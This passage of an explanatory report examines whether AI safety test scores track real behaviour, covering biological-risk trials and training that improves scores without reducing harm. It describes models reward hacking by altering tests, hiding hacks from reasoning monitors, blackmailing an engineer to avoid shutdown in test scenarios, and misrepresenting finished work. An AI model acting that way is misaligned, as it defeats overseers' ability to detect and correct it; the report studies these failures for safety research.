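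The other part of the case is that the possible harm is so large. Suppose that safeguards cost $50 million a year, including the value of the legitimate work they block, and would halve the chance that a model leads to an outbreak costing $1 trillion. They are worth having if that chance is above one in 10,000 a year:

0.5 × 1/10,000 × $1 trillion = $50 million

A trial with 153 people can't show that the risk is below one in 10,000, so a developer that waits for proof of danger may take a risk it would reject if it knew the odds. In a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey argue that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons, and that better tests alone may not prevent a catastrophe.

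The weak point of this argument is that nobody knows the chance either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Nobody has measured how uplift in a trial relates to the likelihood of an outbreak, and forecasts of the completed trial had been far off. Forecasters had expected 27 percent of the model group and 12 percent of the internet group to complete the core tasks. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they saw the results and each other's forecasts, but that agreement doesn't make the estimates accurate.

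Precaution also has drawbacks. Filters that block dangerous questions also block some legitimate ones, including some from people working on vaccines and treatments. If a high written score is enough to justify restrictions, and every leading model has one, the restrictions become permanent unless developers say in advance what evidence would lift them. One company's safeguards also achieve less if an equally capable model is available without them. DeepSeek, whose model tied with Beam on the virology questions, usually publishes its models for anyone to download and modify.

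On balance, the case for acting early is stronger when the decision can be reversed. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten or relax the filters when new evidence arrives, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the written tests, which developers would still use for each release. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. METR considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than the cost. It also wants trials that test whether models help teams of experts. These would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

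## Training that improves the score and not the behaviour

Developers use test scores to change models as well as to judge them. When a model cheats or deceives people in a test, they train it further and test it again. This training is a treatment in the road engineer's sense, and it needs to change behaviour in use as much as it changes the score. A good correlation between score and behaviour before training does not guarantee that it will, as the CAST trial of heart drugs showed.

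AI developers have one advantage over road engineers, since they can try a dozen treatments on copies of the same model. But training adjusts a model towards whatever earns reward, so if the reward depends on the proxy, training will favour any change that improves the proxy, including changes that don't affect the harm.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search it for signs of trouble such as reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score by a shortcut, for example by altering a program's tests instead of fixing the program. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning.

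Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives results from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

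These percentages have different bases, and confusing them can reverse the conclusion. Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start, 112 silent and 888 open. If hacks rose by 26 percent, in line with the features of the solutions, there were 1,260 at the end, 459 silent and 801 open. Silent hacks quadrupled, while open ones fell by only 10 percent. The 61 percent refers to vocabulary, which can shrink much faster than the number of hacks if the model mentions each one more briefly or in other words. Someone who took it for a fall in open hacks would calculate 346 open hacks and 198 silent ones, and wrongly conclude that the penalty had nearly halved the number of hacks.

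Google also looked at a comparable run after it hid the reasoning from grading. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the change in wording. It is less clear that the penalty caused the extra hacking, because models can learn shortcuts during training without a penalty.

A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Dragan and Popa use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise its models for what they write in their reasoning.

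The same kind of accident may have done less damage at OpenAI. According to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, some of the graders OpenAI used in training recent models had access to the models' reasoning. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. One possible explanation is that a grader can have access to the reasoning without basing much of its score on it, whereas Google's penalty was aimed at shortcuts.

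### Training on cases like the test

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, where some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its own models. Their main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives its average rate of misbehaviour after training on different data. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.)

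| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | about 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The small gain from the plain examples is surprising, since each showed the model refusing a temptation much like those in the test. To get better examples, the researchers added instructions about ethics while generating the answers, then removed them before training.

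Training on the advice worked as well as training on the large set of dilemmas, as measured by the three test scenarios. But the advice was much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to talk about it, while in the test the model itself had to act.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure. Training on cases like the test had not reduced misalignment on such separate audits, and the researchers call it risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

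Anthropic had already used this training on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are stronger evidence than this comparison.

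Choosing a less test-like subject was not enough to reduce misbehaviour much. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, hardly lower than with no extra training.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. These rates are not comparable with those in the table because this experiment measured only blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

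The audits are also tests, so they show only that the improvement from some kinds of training carried over from one proxy to a broader one. Nobody has measured how far it carried over to harm in actual use. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests might miss situations in which Claude would act harmfully.

### Why the same score can mean different things

Some simple arithmetic shows how two kinds of training can produce the same score and very different amounts of harm. Divide the situations in which a model does harm into those like the test and all the others:

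fall in total harm = (share of harm in test-like situations × fall there) + (share elsewhere × fall elsewhere)

Suppose test-like situations account for 5 percent of the harm, and two kinds of training, one narrow and one broad, each cut misbehaviour in those situations by 95 percent. The narrow training has no effect elsewhere, so total harm falls by 0.05 × 0.95, or about 5 percent. The broad training also cuts misbehaviour elsewhere by 60 percent, so total harm falls by 0.0475 + 0.95 × 0.6, or about 62 percent. A developer who validated the test on the broad training and then used it to judge the narrow training would overestimate the benefit by a factor of 13.

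A model's written reasoning has the same weakness when used as a proxy for hacking. If a developer fixes the tasks that rewarded a shortcut, the model hacks less and therefore mentions hacking less. If the developer instead penalises the model for mentioning hacks, the mentions become rarer but the hacking does not. Similarly, some road treatments remove encounters between road users, while others change how dangerous each encounter is.

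A developer therefore has to revalidate a test for each new kind of training. One way would be to apply many kinds of training to copies of one model, then check whether the methods that most improve the test score also most improve behaviour in replayed conversations or after release. Medical statisticians recommend the equivalent for surrogate endpoints. Kutasov and colleagues come fairly close to this design, but they used an audit in place of the final outcome and compared only a few broad kinds of training.

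A theory of how training changes behaviour could reduce the number of comparisons needed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

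This makes another of Anthropic's results harder to interpret. Kutasov and colleagues made their safety training more varied by adding more complex instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Scores on the three scenarios then improved faster. If varied training strengthens whatever behaviour works in every setting, that behaviour could be good conduct or a habit of pleasing the grader. A test in which the model can guess what the grader wants would not distinguish between them.

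### Safety scores that follow general ability

Training can also raise a safety score by making a model more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined each model's results on standard ability tests into a single capability score, then checked how closely its results on safety benchmarks followed that score. Many followed it closely, including a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions and a test of moral judgement. Others did not, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. A company could therefore present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

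A safety score can correlate with general ability and still be accurate, since a more capable model may well repeat fewer misconceptions. But if the score predicts behaviour no better than general ability does, it can't show whether the safety work had any effect. Conflict counts that rise and fall with traffic volume have much the same problem.

A close correlation across models also doesn't show what effect a particular treatment has, because the models differ in size, data and developer all at once. Kutasov and colleagues cut Sonnet 4's misbehaviour from 22 percent to about 1 percent with 3 million tokens of advice. That is far too little text to make the model much more capable, so a change in general ability is unlikely to explain the result.

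*Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean et al., 2025) later found more basic faults in how researchers build benchmarks. Of the 445 benchmarks it reviewed, only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without these, a reader can't tell a real improvement from luck. If one model misbehaves in 9 of 300 runs and another in 3 of 300, their rates are 3 percent and 1 percent, but two equally safe models would show a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

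*why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek V4 Pro, also compared many other models. Those that cheated more on long tasks tended to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a software tool that does not exist. These questions take far fewer resources to run than long tasks, so they might help to identify models that need closer testing. But they would be a poor target for training, because a developer could teach a model to admit that it doesn't recognise a tool without making it any more honest about unfinished work. The study suggests that the link between the two behaviours may come from a general tendency to bluff or from something else the models share, such as their developers' priorities.

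### Held-out tests and other remedies

The usual remedy is a held-out test, which developers keep separate from the training data. The Anthropic experiments are good evidence for it, because the separate audit revealed a difference that the three scenarios had missed. But a held-out test becomes less useful each time developers use it to choose between versions of a model.

Suppose a team trains 20 versions that all misbehave 5 percent of the time, and the test measures each rate with a standard error of 1 percentage point. The version with the lowest score will score about 3 percent by luck. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their training data and compared them on the same three scenarios, so some of their lowest rates may be slightly too low. Luck of this size can't explain a fall from 22 percent to 1 percent, but it could easily change which of two good datasets appears better.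 Retesting the chosen version on a test that wasn't used to choose it would remove this bias.

Tests also need replacing, because developers know what the old ones measure. A year after Anthropic's original blackmail tests, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues used new scenarios and found four more kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*). These are case studies, so they show that such failures still happen but not how often.

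New tests can also reveal abilities in models that have already been released. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, but nobody knew this when Google released it because no benchmark for that ability existed yet.

Using several measures helps if they fail for different reasons. In Google's accidental experiment, hacking appeared to fall when judged by the reasoning but rise when judged by the solutions, and this disagreement showed that something was wrong. Two monitors that both read the reasoning might have agreed and both been wrong. Reasoning can also be uninformative when nobody has penalised it. *why do models task game* found that models which misrepresented their work often didn't mention a plan to deceive in their reasoning, and wrote only something like a note that they would now summarise what they had done.

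OpenAI tracks two measures of how far a model's reasoning can be trusted for monitoring. The first is how well the model solves problems without writing any reasoning, since a model that can do more this way gives monitors less to read. The second is how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better initial training on text and some changes to a model's design improved problem-solving without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase control. A developer who tracked only control could therefore miss a loss of monitorability caused by a new design. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude from them that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

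A stricter remedy is to keep a measure out of the training reward altogether. Google's comparison run supports this, since mentions of hacking held roughly steady once the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The drawback is that developers can't use their best detector directly to correct the behaviour it detects. They have to find and fix the cause, such as a task that rewards a shortcut.

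Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a way to make reasoning more useful for monitoring without using a monitor in training. They reward a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output:

information in the reasoning = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty left after reading the reasoning

They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had learned to evade a monitor, and one had been trained on artificial documents. Monitoring improved for all three, and because this training did not involve a monitor, the models could not have just learned to satisfy one. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been deliberately degraded, which matters because degraded reasoning may be unusually easy to improve.

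Keeping the reasoning out of the reward does not fully protect it. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that, in a small model, a penalty on the final answer alone can still change the reasoning.
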